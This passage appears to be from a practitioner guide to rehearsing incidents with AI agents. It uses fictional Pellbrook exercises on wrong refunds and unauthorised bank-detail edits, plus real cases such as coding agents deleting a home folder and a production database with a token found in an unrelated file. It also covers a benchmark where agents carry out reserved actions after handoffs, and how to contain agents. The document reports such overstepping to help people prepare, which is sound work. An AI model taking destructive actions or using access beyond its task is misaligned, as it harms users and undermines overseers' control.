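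The people who can recognise the mistake are therefore the product-safety manager, who wrote the notice, and any supervisor who reads a few cases with the notice open. Ten cases are enough, because nearly all of them would be in the batch if the agent had understood the recall. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) recommends a similar check as routine. In its worked example of a refunds agent, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. The guidance does not define "regularly", and a weekly review would have missed the whole of Tuesday's incident at Pellbrook. A facilitator can ask when somebody last read one of the agent's decisions, and whether anyone reads more of them after a new recall.

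### Whether it counts as an incident

The security lead may reasonably answer that this is a customer-service problem. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a government-backed framework from the Japan AI Safety Institute, defines an ordinary incident as one that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break a law or a security or acceptable-use policy. Pellbrook's agent had authority and put no information at risk. The framework also defines a wider "AI incident", in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or the organisation. It is debatable whether overpaying customers violates ethical norms or safety standards, and Pellbrook has never decided how much loss it would tolerate. The US agencies' definition of a control incident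 does not cover this case.

Others also treat such errors as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the invented login policy as Incident 1039, under the title *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*. Kovrr recommends sorting events by type of impact first and leaving the cause for later. One of its types is incorrect output that affects individuals. This approach suits Pellbrook at 15:15, when the players know that money is going to the wrong people but not why.

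These refunds should count as an incident because a single misreading has produced hundreds of wrong payments and is still producing them. Declaring an incident puts one manager in charge and gets an engineer to the phone. Not every wrong refund can be treated this way, since human staff at any retailer approve some every week and an incident team that had to deal with each one would do nothing else. Pellbrook could set a threshold in advance, such as £2,000 of suspected wrong payments from one cause, so that the security lead doesn't have to argue about what counts as an incident while the agent keeps paying.

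### Stopping the agent or narrowing what it may do

The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that responders often cannot tell which part of an agent is at fault, so they tend to shut down the whole agent and interrupt work that was going well. It advises them to treat each outside connection and each module as something they can cut off separately. In one of its fictional cases, an attacker plants text in the reference material of a call centre's AI, which then starts telling everyone that returns are free. The company cannot find the cause and suspends its use of AI, and its employees conclude that it is too early to trust the technology. The institute has no measurements of the harm a needless shutdown does.

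At Pellbrook, stopping the agent completely would delay ordinary returns, which it may be deciding correctly, as well as refunds for recalled blenders. Lowering the refund limit would be a poor fix because every blender costs £60. A limit of £100 would not affect the blender refunds, while a limit of £50 would block all of them, including those that are due, along with refunds on every other item above £50.

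Sending the decisions to people would work if Pellbrook had enough staff to review them. At four minutes a case, 90 cases an hour would occupy six people. If Pellbrook can spare only two, the queue will grow by 60 cases an hour. The approval screen also has to show the batch number beside the wording of the recall. Otherwise staff will probably approve whatever the agent proposes.

The most precise remedy is to block the agent's payment requests for the blender and let it keep handling everything else. An engineer would have to build that block into the program that passes the agent's requests to the payment provider, because the agent could misread a new written instruction as it did the old one. The players should ask whether anyone has built such a block and how long it takes to apply. They should also ask how they know that the agent has misread only this notice.

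While they discuss it, wrong payments continue at £4,860 an hour. Money already paid out is hard to recover, but a customer who waits until tomorrow loses little, since UK law generally gives a trader 14 days to pay a refund it has agreed. The danger from the loose blade is more urgent, but a refund does not remove it, and the product-safety manager can tell owners again to stop using the blender whether or not the agent is running. So unless the block is ready to apply, it is better to stop the agent completely, check a sample of its other refunds, and restart it without blender refunds as soon as the sample looks right. The institute's warning is then a reason to plan a quick restart. An agent whose work cannot safely wait, such as one that dispatches repair crews to gas leaks, would need a different answer.

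A survey commissioned by Sinch, a communications company, suggests that companies often withdraw customer-service agents. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of the more than 2,500 industry leaders polled said they had shut down or rolled back such an agent because of governance failures. The figure combines shutdowns with rollbacks, so it does not show how many companies narrowed an agent and kept it running.

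### Finding the affected decisions and correcting them

Stopping the agent does not undo the refunds it has already made. The payment log contains all 600, but Pellbrook also has to find customers whom the agent promised a refund but had not yet paid. The agent may have told some people to throw their blenders away. It may also have misread earlier recalls in the same way, so the search should cover every decision in which it relied on a recall notice. In the Air Canada decision, the airline's employee promised to correct the chatbot, but the decision does not mention a search for other passengers who had received the same answer.

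The legal adviser then has to say whether the company can reclaim the money. English law generally allows someone who has paid by mistake to ask for the money back, but a recipient who changed their position in good faith because of the payment may have a defence. A customer who threw away a working blender because the agent told her to has a good argument for keeping her £60. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, summarised by the Japan AI Safety Institute, takes a related approach, though it binds nobody until a country adopts it. Under it, a customer could not rely on an automated action that the company had not reasonably expected if she knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. This might apply to a customer who had read the whole recall and knew that her blender was outside the batch.

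Reclaiming the money may not be worthwhile even where the law allows it. If each letter and the correspondence after it cost £10, and half the customers paid, Pellbrook would recover £16,200 and spend £5,400. It would gain £10,800 but annoy 540 customers. A careless letter could also lead the owner of a recalled blender to think the blender was safe. Insurance might not help. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes Lloyd's of London policies that cover court claims against a business by people whom its AI has harmed, but no customer is suing Pellbrook over these payments.

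The customer whom staff refused at 15:50 has a fair complaint, because her neighbour received £60 for the same blender. But 6,660 other owners outside the batch have also received nothing, and paying them all would cost £399,600. Reclaiming the mistaken payments would treat everyone alike, but with the drawbacks already described. Pellbrook could instead let those payments stand, tell the recipients about the mistake, and refuse new claims under the recall. It would still pay anyone to whom the agent had promised a refund before 15:40, since those customers may have relied on the promise, as Moffatt did. Customers would still be treated differently depending on when they wrote, but the company could explain why. It could not defend paying only those who complain loudly, so the facilitator should challenge any player who suggests quietly giving the refused customer a voucher.

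Pellbrook should correct the refund rule. The credential worked as intended, and a new one would allow the same mistakes. The Competition and Markets Authority recommends refining the agent's prompts or workflows quickly when it gets refunds wrong. Pellbrook could have the program compare the customer's batch number with the recall before it pays, and could then run the 600 cases through the corrected agent. Staff now know that the agent should approve 60 of them and refuse 540.

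An overcorrection could do more legal damage than the original error. If somebody tells the agent to refuse refunds on every blender outside the batch, it will also refuse customers whose blender is faulty for another reason or who have changed their minds within the legal period. The authority lists the rights of both groups among those a refunds agent has to respect. The authority also holds a business responsible for an AI agent just as for an employee, and a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

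### The daily total that nobody set

Until 17:00 the players have been discussing a plain case of bad judgement, but the finance director's statement complicates it. The mandate caps each refund at £200 but doesn't limit the number of refunds or their total. At 90 refunds an hour, an agent that paid the maximum every time could pay out £432,000 in a day without breaking a rule. Probably nobody at Pellbrook ever accepted that figure.

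The good-outcome test here is whether the finance director would have objected if all 600 refunds had been due. If not, her objection is to the mistakes, and the case remains a wrong authorised decision. If she would still have wanted someone to ask her before £36,000 left the company in a day, the agent lacked the authority to pay that total, and both failures occurred. Each mistaken refund was a wrong authorised decision, and the agent's ability to keep paying with no limit on the total was an unintended authorisation.

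She may, however, be naming a limit now only because the total is embarrassing. The facilitator can ask what figure she would have given the day before, but people are bad at judging what they would have said. The company's rules for its human managers are better evidence. If the head of customer service needs a signature to spend more than £10,000 in a day, she could not have authorised the agent to spend £36,000, because she did not have that power herself. If Pellbrook has no such rule for its managers, the note-taker should record that the limit was unclear and leave the label open.

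Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes a case without this difficulty. A British shop owner claimed on Reddit that a customer had talked his chatbot into giving 80% off an order of more than £8,000. Nobody has verified the story, but if he is right that he never authorised the discount, the authority was missing from a single transaction. Digital Today mentions a closer parallel to Pellbrook, a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Each order may have looked acceptable by itself.

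With a daily limit of £10,000 on blender refunds, the agent would have had to stop shortly before 11:00, after about £9,000 of wrong payments. The limit would also have interrupted a recall that the agent was handling perfectly, and someone would have had to review the cases and raise the limit. That check is worth the interruption on a recall day. The head of customer service can propose the figure, but the finance director has to accept it before the agent restarts, and the after-action report should name both.

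## Rehearsing an action that nobody meant to authorise

In the second exercise, Pellbrook's refunds agent changes customers' bank details. The changes may all be correct, but nobody at the company meant the agent to make them. The players may never find a loss, and the quickest way to stop the agent would also stop the staff. As before, Pellbrook and its figures are fictional.

### The failed refunds

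Pellbrook normally pays a refund back to the customer's card. If the customer has closed that account, the payment fails, and Pellbrook sends a bank transfer instead, using the bank details on the customer's record. The facilitator tells the players:

- The agent's mandate lets it decide refunds of up to £200 each. It doesn't mention bank details.
- Only finance clerks may change a customer's bank details, and they have to phone the customer first. Fraudsters sometimes write to a company in a customer's name and supply a new account number, and the call is there to catch them.
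- Bank transfers go out once a day, at noon. A second AI agent, the payout agent, prepares them.
- It is 09:50 on a Thursday.

The facilitator also tells the head of customer service, and nobody else, that Pellbrook had 500 failed refunds waiting and that last night she told the refunds agent to clear them. She may not think to mention it.

The facilitator withholds the remaining facts. The agent's credential is the key to a service account, an account for software rather than a person. Finance set up the account for payments, but it can also edit bank details. The agent's tool passes on any request that the payments system will accept under that key. Many of the 500 customers had mentioned a newer account number in an old message. At 09:00 the agent starts copying those numbers into the customers' records, at four a minute. It has made 200 edits by 09:50 and 280 by 10:10, when the security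 lead declares an incident. An engineer stops the agent at 10:30, after 360 edits.

### The six injects

| Time | What the facilitator reads out | Question | A good answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | A customer has received an automatic email saying that her bank details have changed. She didn't ask for this and thinks somebody has broken into her account. The security tools show no alerts. | Customer service supervisor: whom do you tell, and what do you check first? | The change log for her record, and a search for other changes by the same account |
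| 10:10 | The log shows 280 edits since 09:00, all by the payments service account. | Security lead: is this an incident? | A declaration that doesn't wait for the cause |
| 10:15 | The engineer on duty says the refunds agent uses that account, and she can revoke its key in a minute. A clerk adds that the staff refunds screen uses the same key, so human refunds would stop too. | Head of customer service: do you want her to revoke it? | A comparison with other ways to stop the edits, and the name of whoever can accept the cost |
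| 10:30 | The engineer has stopped the agent after 360 edits. The payout agent still has all 360 refunds in its noon run. | Engineer: what else is still acting on the agent's work? | A hold on those transfers, and a search for other tasks the agent passed on |
| 11:30 | Clerks have phoned 40 of the customers, including the one who complained. All 40 say the new details are correct. | Finance director: is it still an incident? | A reason that doesn't depend on the edits being right, and a plan for the other 320 |
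| 14:00 | The developer who connected the agent says he used the payments account because it already worked. Nobody can find a request for access to bank details. | Managing director: who granted this permission, and who was entitled to? | A name, or an admission that nobody decided, and then a decision to remove the power or approve it openly |

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a scenario published by the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, involves a similar fault. A support agent at a small booking-software company starts editing the records of customers not mentioned in the support ticket. Its credential gives access to every customer's data, and nobody had put it on the list of keys to replace every ninety days. The players have to act before they know whether the cause is the company's own software, an outsider with the key, or a customer who wrote a ticket that manipulated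 the agent. Pellbrook's facilitator should leave the same possibilities open until at least 10:30. One of the consultancy's ground rules is also worth borrowing: some reports in the story will turn out to be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players.

### Why accurate edits are still an incident

At 11:30 some players will want to close the incident, since the customers are happy and their refunds can now go through. The facilitator can ask the finance director whether she would let the agent handle the remaining 140 the same way tomorrow. She should refuse, because the agent took account numbers from the kind of message that the clerk's call exists to check, and it would have made the same edit if a fraudster had sent the message. The 40 correct answers mean that no fraudster had written in those customers' names, so they don't show whether the agent would have noticed one.

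The head of customer service can reasonably argue that she authorised the edits by implication, since the agent could hardly clear the failed refunds without new bank details. An order for paper implies paying for delivery in the same way. Her argument would be good if Pellbrook had no rule about bank details, but the company had reserved these changes for the clerks, and she couldn't pass on a power she didn't have. The argument is somewhat stronger if the clerks have stopped making the calls. A facilitator can ask the player from finance how many of the last ten changes she phoned about. If she phoned about only two, the company's real practice is looser than its rule, and the note-taker should record that.

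A random sample of 40 could also miss every mistake. If 25 of the 360 edits were wrong, this would happen about one time in twenty. Each wrong edit could send a refund to a stranger, so the clerks need to phone everyone. At five minutes a call, the other 320 calls would take four clerks nearly seven hours.

### Four ways to contain the agent

Most companies would have to make the 10:15 decision manually. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security workers. Only 11% of respondents' organisations automatically block an agent that exceeds its role. Another 38% require someone to approve the action first, and 24% only record it.

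| Option | What it stops | What it misses | What it breaks at Pellbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | New requests from this agent | The key, which still works, and any work the agent has passed on | All the agent's refunds, including correct ones |
| Revoke the credential | Every program that uses the key | Other credentials, and transfers already in the payout agent's queue | The agent's refunds and the staff's |
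| Block edits to bank details | The harmful action | Other unintended powers of the same account | Clerks' changes too, if the block applies to the whole account |
| End standing delegations | Work that would continue without the agent | New edits, if the agent is still running | Legitimate payments in the same queue |

To stop the process, the engineer ends the program that runs the agent. She should first check whether another program restarts it automatically. Stopping the agent can leave work half done. For example, a record may have new bank details but no note that the refund needs another attempt. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, his slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work. The agent's record of its current task may also disappear with the process. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly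 detection and agent containment* advises capturing evidence before isolating an agent.

Revoking the credential stops the agent at the payments system, which then refuses the key whoever presents it. That makes revocation the best choice against a stolen key, but it would also cut off the forty members of staff who share the agent's key. NHI Management Group, an industry body concerned with the accounts that software uses, calls containment by identity alone "too blunt" where several workflows share a credential. Pellbrook could issue a separate key for the staff screen and then revoke the old one, but it would have to stop the agent some other way while an engineer made the change. Google Cloud advises disabling a service account that may be compromised, and points to separate advice on disabling unused accounts before deleting them. A disabled account is easier to restore than a deleted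 one if the payments team discovers that something else depended on it.

An engineer can block the edits by removing the permission from the service account, which also prevents the clerks from making changes through it, or by having the program that carries out the agent's requests reject these edits. Refunds continue either way. But the agent still has the goal of clearing the list and may try something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* cautions that a blocked request should not quietly become an instruction to find another route. If Pellbrook leaves the agent running, somebody has to watch its next requests.

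A standing delegation is authority that the agent has passed on or set up and that remains in effect without it. It may be a scheduled job, an access token it gave to another program, or a task it gave to a second agent. At Pellbrook it is the noon run. The payout agent has its own key, so it will pay the 360 refunds even if the engineer has stopped the refunds agent and revoked the shared key. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop discussed the same difficulty, noting that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and connected services.

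The responder has to find these delegations before ending them. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving each delegation an identifier and a reference to the delegation it came from. A responder could then list everything that descends from one task, even if a second agent ran elsewhere and left a separate log. Without such a record, Pellbrook's engineer has to search the job queues and ask colleagues.

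At 10:15 the edits have not yet moved any money, which makes the following order sensible:

1. Save the agent's current log, if that takes only a minute or two.
2. Stop the agent's process.
3. Watch the change log for two minutes. At the old rate, eight more edits would appear.
4. If edits continue, revoke the shared key at once and accept that staff refunds will stop, because something other than the agent is using it.
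5. Hold the noon transfers to the changed accounts.
6. Remove the permission to edit bank details from the service account, and give the agent and the staff screen separate keys.

Step 3 lets the team act before it knows the cause, and also helps to find it. If the edits stop when the agent stops, it is much less likely that a thief was using the key independently, though an attacker could still have misled the agent. If the agent were deleting files, too many could be lost while the engineer saved the log, so the engineer should go straight to step 2.

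Saul recommends settling such choices in advance with a decision tree for each AI system. The tree sets out what the system does for the business, the containment options, the downsides of each option and who may accept them. He wants engineers and business owners to test it together. At Pellbrook the engineer can revoke the key, but she shouldn't have to decide alone whether customers in the queue can wait for their refunds.

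### How limits disappear when one agent hands work to another

The refunds agent might tell the payout agent that 360 customers have new bank details and are ready for payment, but leave out the rule that a clerk must phone first. The payout agent's key lets it pay any account on a customer's record, so it has no reason to hold the transfers. Together, the two agents can send money to an account that no person has checked.

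*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often limits disappear in this way. It contains 600 ordinary office tasks in eight fields, including finance, customer support and healthcare. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions until they approve them. For example, one user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments but not to issue any before approval, though the agents have the tool to issue them. An average task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and eleven tools. Nobody attacks the agents or plants misleading text, so any breach comes from the way they divide up and pass on the work.

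The researchers ran every task separately with a single agent, with peer networks and with supervisor trees. In a peer network, two to eight agents pass work to each other without an overall supervisor. In a supervisor tree, a lead agent divides the task and hands the parts down through one to three levels. Only the agents at the bottom use the tools. The table gives averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent carried out a reserved action |
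|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisor tree, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Supervisor tree, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Supervisor tree, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding the third level raised completion by half a point and unauthorised action by eight points. Deeper trees did not lose the user's limit more often. At every depth, more than seven in ten losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra levels gave agents more opportunities to act on instructions that already lacked the limit.

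With three levels, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1.0%. Sol still lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, but it seldom went on to carry out a reserved action. When the researchers kept Sol as the lead and gave the work to GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper model, the rate of reserved actions across the supervisor trees rose to 24.9%, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Companies have a financial reason to combine models this way, and testing the lead model alone would not have revealed the problem.

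Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. A separate checker that compared each pending action with the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions with every model, and completion fell by only 1.6 points overall. In the other remedy, agents passed along a list of permissions that each agent could shorten but not extend. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents passed on too few permissions, so the system blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the work required. The results suggest that Pellbrook's payout agent should look for the clerk's record of a phone call instead of relying on what the refunds agent tells it.

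These rates come from simulated workplaces, so they don't show how often agents in real companies overstep. The tasks were all in English, and none involved coding. Deeper trees also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause. Fixed rules identified the reserved actions, but a single language model judged whether an agent had lost the limit. The results for Sol are all multiples of 0.5%, which would be very unlikely with 600 tasks and suggests that the researchers may have used only 200 for that model.

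The benchmark's users also always state what they are withholding, unlike the head of customer service in Pellbrook, who never mentioned bank details when she told the agent to clear the list. Her instruction contained no limit that the agents could have lost, so a checker that relied on her request alone might have allowed the edits.

### Two real deletions

In July 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI investor, asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records his report that a sub-agent reviewing the work deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder, which normally holds a user's documents and settings. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the software developer Bruno Lemos then reported that the same model had deleted the production database for his live service.

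Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. They happened most often when users had turned on full access mode without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what software can reach. The model tried to change the setting that tells programs where the home folder is, in order to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

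Codex therefore had technical permission to delete the home folder, but Shumer's request covered only one project. The edge of a project folder is a fixed limit, like a £50 cap on refunds, so Codex exceeded its authority even if it crossed the limit by accident. Calling the deletion a "mistake" does not make it a wrong authorised decision. A user who turns on full access shares responsibility for the wide permission, but he has not asked the agent to delete his documents. This type of deletion command bypasses the Mac's Trash, so recovery depends mainly on whether the user has a backup that the agent could not reach.

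The PocketOS case began with a permission that the company apparently didn't know it had given. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database that car rental firms used for bookings and payments. One request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted both the database and the backups stored with it.

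According to the AI Incident Database, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026, and the agent was working on a task in staging, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. A press report in the database adds that the agent had hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Somebody had reportedly created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data. PocketOS had meant the agent to repair a test system, so this was an unintended authorisation.

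The disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway helped PocketOS recover data and improved its own safeguards. Revoking only the credential issued to the agent would not have disabled the token in the file, so an exercise should cover the credentials an agent can read as well as the one it normally uses. The deletion was also too quick for anyone to interrupt. Kovrr argues that irreversible actions most need a person's confirmation beforehand. Pellbrook's edits are easier to reverse, provided its system keeps the old account numbers.

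Crane's headline also says that the agent "confessed in writing". This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action even when the explanation is false. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs created by the system that received the request. Those logs are Railway's record of the deletion for PocketOS and the payments system's change log for Pellbrook.

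### Responding and recovering under the US agencies' ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but it "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". A refunds agent is more modest than the systems the agencies have in mind, but based on the last column, much of the sequence still seems to suit an ordinary company.

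| Stage | The agencies' practice | A version for Pellbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give the agent its own key, for refunds only |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Run this exercise, and agree in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Send an alert when software changes bank details without a recorded call |
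| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Test the alert, and make sure the agent can't alter the log |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save the change log, the agent's requests and the messages it used |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agent and hold the noon transfers |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Show that the new key can't edit bank details |
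| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Phone the 360 customers |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Ask the legal adviser whether the data protection regulator must know |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Consider a short account for other retailers |

The agencies want an organisation to respond by preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its working environment and its logs, including requests that a system refused. According to the National Law Review, people should then verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The organisation should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and investigate them for the same fault. It should also revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close any route the agent could use to resume the activity.

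Pellbrook rents its model, so it has no weights to preserve, but it can record the model version, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. According to the TechRadar article, the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of its own systems. Pellbrook therefore needs to know how to get the vendor's record and how long each side keeps its records. OpenAI told the Australian government about one breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the breach left to examine. The advice to investigate similar agents applies unchanged, because any other program that uses the payments service account has the same unintended power.

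Recovery at Pellbrook has two parts, and the agencies' practices mostly cover the first, which is restoring the agent. Under these practices, the organisation should rebuild the agent from verified versions of its components and confirm that the monitors, shutdown mechanism and permission limits work. It should then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Pellbrook could run the replay with invented customers on a test copy of its payments system, where the first attempt to edit bank details should now fail. The practices also include ways to recover without teaching a model the wrong behaviour during training, but a retailer that only rents a model can ignore these.

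The other part is repairing the records. Kovrr observes that such a case has no malware to remove and recovery is mostly work on data. Restoring all 360 old account numbers would be quick, but it would bring back details that Pellbrook knows don't work. It is better to keep the transfers on hold, mark the new account numbers as unverified, and release each refund after a clerk has called the customer on a phone number recorded before the incident. If a customer rejects the new details, the clerk restores the old ones and asks for a working account.

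During those calls, the legal adviser has to consider the deadline for reporting a data breach. Under UK data protection law, unauthorised alteration of personal data can be a breach even if nobody outside the company saw it. The company normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Forty correct answers would help Pellbrook argue that the risk was low, but it should write down its reasons whether or not it notifies the regulator.

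The agencies also advise organisations to resume an agent's work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, as The Vanguard USA reports, and to document the remaining risk. Under this advice, Pellbrook has to settle the 14:00 question before it restarts the agent. If nobody can say who gave the agent permission to edit bank details, the managing director can still decide whether it should have that permission from now on. The finance clerks' rule gives her good reason to refuse. The agent can then go back to deciding refunds under its own key, and the clerks can take over the 140 failed refunds it hadn't reached.

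## Timing the response with the tools already in place

In both Pellbrook exercises, 40 minutes pass from the first sign of trouble until the agent stops. In that time, the agent pays another 60 refunds in the first exercise and changes another 160 bank details in the second. Pellbrook could try to shorten the 40 minutes or notice the problem sooner. To compare these options, the note-taker has to record the same moments in both exercises.

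### Eight moments to record

| Moment | What counts | Where to find the time |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | The earliest action that people later judge wrong or unauthorised | Payment report or application change log |
| First notice | A person at the company reads or hears of a symptom | Help-desk ticket, email or phone record |
| Declaration | Someone entitled to do so calls it an incident | Incident ticket or chat message |
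| Stop | The receiving system accepts its last harmful request | Payment or application log, with the model provider's console as a cross-check |
| Full list of effects | A named person signs a list and states how they searched | Application log, payment report, customers' messages |
| Source of the authority found | Someone produces the document or setting behind the agent's power, or admits that nobody decided | Mandate, access requests, identity system |
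| Reversal | Staff have corrected the last item on the list, or chosen to leave it | Payment report or change log |
| Notification | The customer, partner or regulator receives the news | Sent mail, regulator's receipt |

Teams can easily record the stop too early. An engineer who disables an account at 10:28 may report that the agent stopped then, but some access tokens keep working for an hour or so after the account is disabled. The last edit in the payments system's change log shows when the agent actually stopped. The model provider's console typically shows how many requests reached the model and when, but not what the agent did in Pellbrook's own systems.

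First notice can go wrong in the opposite way, because a warning may exist for hours before anyone reads it. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, analysed a July 2026 attack in which an autonomous agent issued about 20,000 commands against an AI company. The company's tools raised alerts over a weekend, but gave them too low a severity to page anyone on call. The note-taker should therefore write down when a signal first appeared and when a person read it. In the bank-details exercise, the first automatic email to a customer probably went out soon after 09:00, but Pellbrook learned of the problem only when a customer complained at 09:50.

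Identity logs, which record what each account signs in to, help less than players may expect because the refunds agent and forty members of staff share one key. An entry shows which account was used, but not who or what used it. The pace of edits is a better clue, since a clerk who phones each customer for five minutes can't make four edits a minute.

The US agencies' ten practices include keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they also include sharing the resulting timeline with the responders of any affected outside party. Everyone has to use the same time zone for this to work.

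### Only today's tools count

When players say how they would find or stop a problem, they may use only tools available to the company that day. The tool must already be switched on for the affected system, and someone on shift must have access to it. If the problem is in the payments system, a log that covers only the website doesn't count. A product that the company plans to buy next quarter doesn't count either.

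Without this rule, players tend to propose capabilities they have seen in product demonstrations. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, a co-founder of JetStream Security says his firm's platform can isolate and restart one rogue agent without shutting down the whole system. That would make the 10:15 decision at Pellbrook much easier, but Pellbrook doesn't own the product. A player who proposes to "isolate the agent" therefore has to explain how the engineer would do it with the shared key and the existing payments system.

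The SANS Institute advises companies to approve, before an incident, any AI model they will need to analyse evidence, because getting access can take weeks. This is a practical reason to limit players to the tools already in place. The institute also warns that a commercial model's safety controls may block it from processing material from an attack. A player who plans to have an AI assistant read the logs should try it with an invented sample during the exercise.

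A team whose new monitoring tool goes live next week can work out its response times both with and without it, as long as the after-action report uses the times without it. The difference gives the finance director a rough idea of what the tool is worth.

The note-taker won't be able to enter a time in every row. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions. If nobody can name a record that would supply a time, the note-taker should write "no record" rather than guess, because a guess would hide the gap.

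### Estimated and demonstrated times

Each time recorded on the sheet needs a label: "estimated" if a participant said how long the step would take, or "demonstrated" if somebody did the step while the note-taker timed it. Without the labels, someone reading the sheet a month later couldn't tell a confident estimate from a measurement.

Look-ups are the easiest steps to demonstrate, since reading a log changes nothing. Suppose Pellbrook's security lead says it would take five minutes to find out what the payments service account can do. An analyst who already has access tries it in the meeting and gets a list of permissions in four minutes, but needs another thirty to find someone who can explain what the permission names mean. The note-taker records five minutes as the estimate and 34 as the demonstrated time. (These figures are invented, like everything else about Pellbrook.)

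The SANS Institute publishes nine questions whose answers "you can put a clock on". For one of them, the team picks a service account at random, finds out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach, and times the search. Others cover how long it would take to assemble a single coherent timeline, and when the company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". SANS sells courses in the skills the questions test, but a team can try the questions for free.

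The stop needs more care, because nobody should revoke a live key during a discussion. Pellbrook could run a copy of the agent in a test environment with invented customers and let it make four edits a minute. Someone gives the order to stop, and the note-taker times how long it takes for the last edit to appear in the log. If that takes 12 minutes, the team can use that figure instead of the script's 20 minutes between declaration and stop, and the agent's total would fall from 360 edits to 328. This goes slightly beyond a tabletop exercise as JAMK defines it, but it takes little time and gives the group a measured result to discuss.

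AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which ExecutiveGov says was raised at the NIST workshop as a difficulty in reproducing incidents. The engineer should therefore run the stop test several times and record the slowest result. Even that result comes from an engineer who knew the test was coming. SANS asks whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The company can't find that out from a test on a Thursday morning, so it would need to send a page at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and see who responds.

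IT Brew cites a WanAware survey in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, while just 26% believed they could work out the impact within minutes. WanAware sells monitoring software, and the article gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact questions. The respondents were also estimating their own abilities, and nobody timed them. The gap is still believable, because Pellbrook's engineer can revoke a key in a minute, while the clerks need most of a working day to find out which of 360 account numbers are right.

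### From minutes to refunds and edits

If an agent works at a steady pace, its total depends on two numbers:

**actions taken = rate × time from first action to stop**

The blender refunds run at 90 an hour, or 1.5 a minute, for the 400 minutes from 09:00 to 15:40, which gives 600 refunds. The bank-detail edits run at four a minute for the 90 minutes from 09:00 to 10:30, which gives 360 edits. The formula counts every action, right or wrong, so the 600 refunds include the 60 that were due.

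| | Blender refunds | Bank-detail edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.5 a minute | 4 a minute |
| Time from first action to stop | 400 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Actions taken | 600 | 360 |
| Time before anyone noticed | 360 minutes (90%) | 50 minutes (56%) |
| Actions prevented if the agent had stopped at first notice | 60 (10%) | 160 (44%) |
| Actions prevented if someone had noticed after 10 minutes and the stop had still taken 40 more | 525 (88%) | 160 (44%) |

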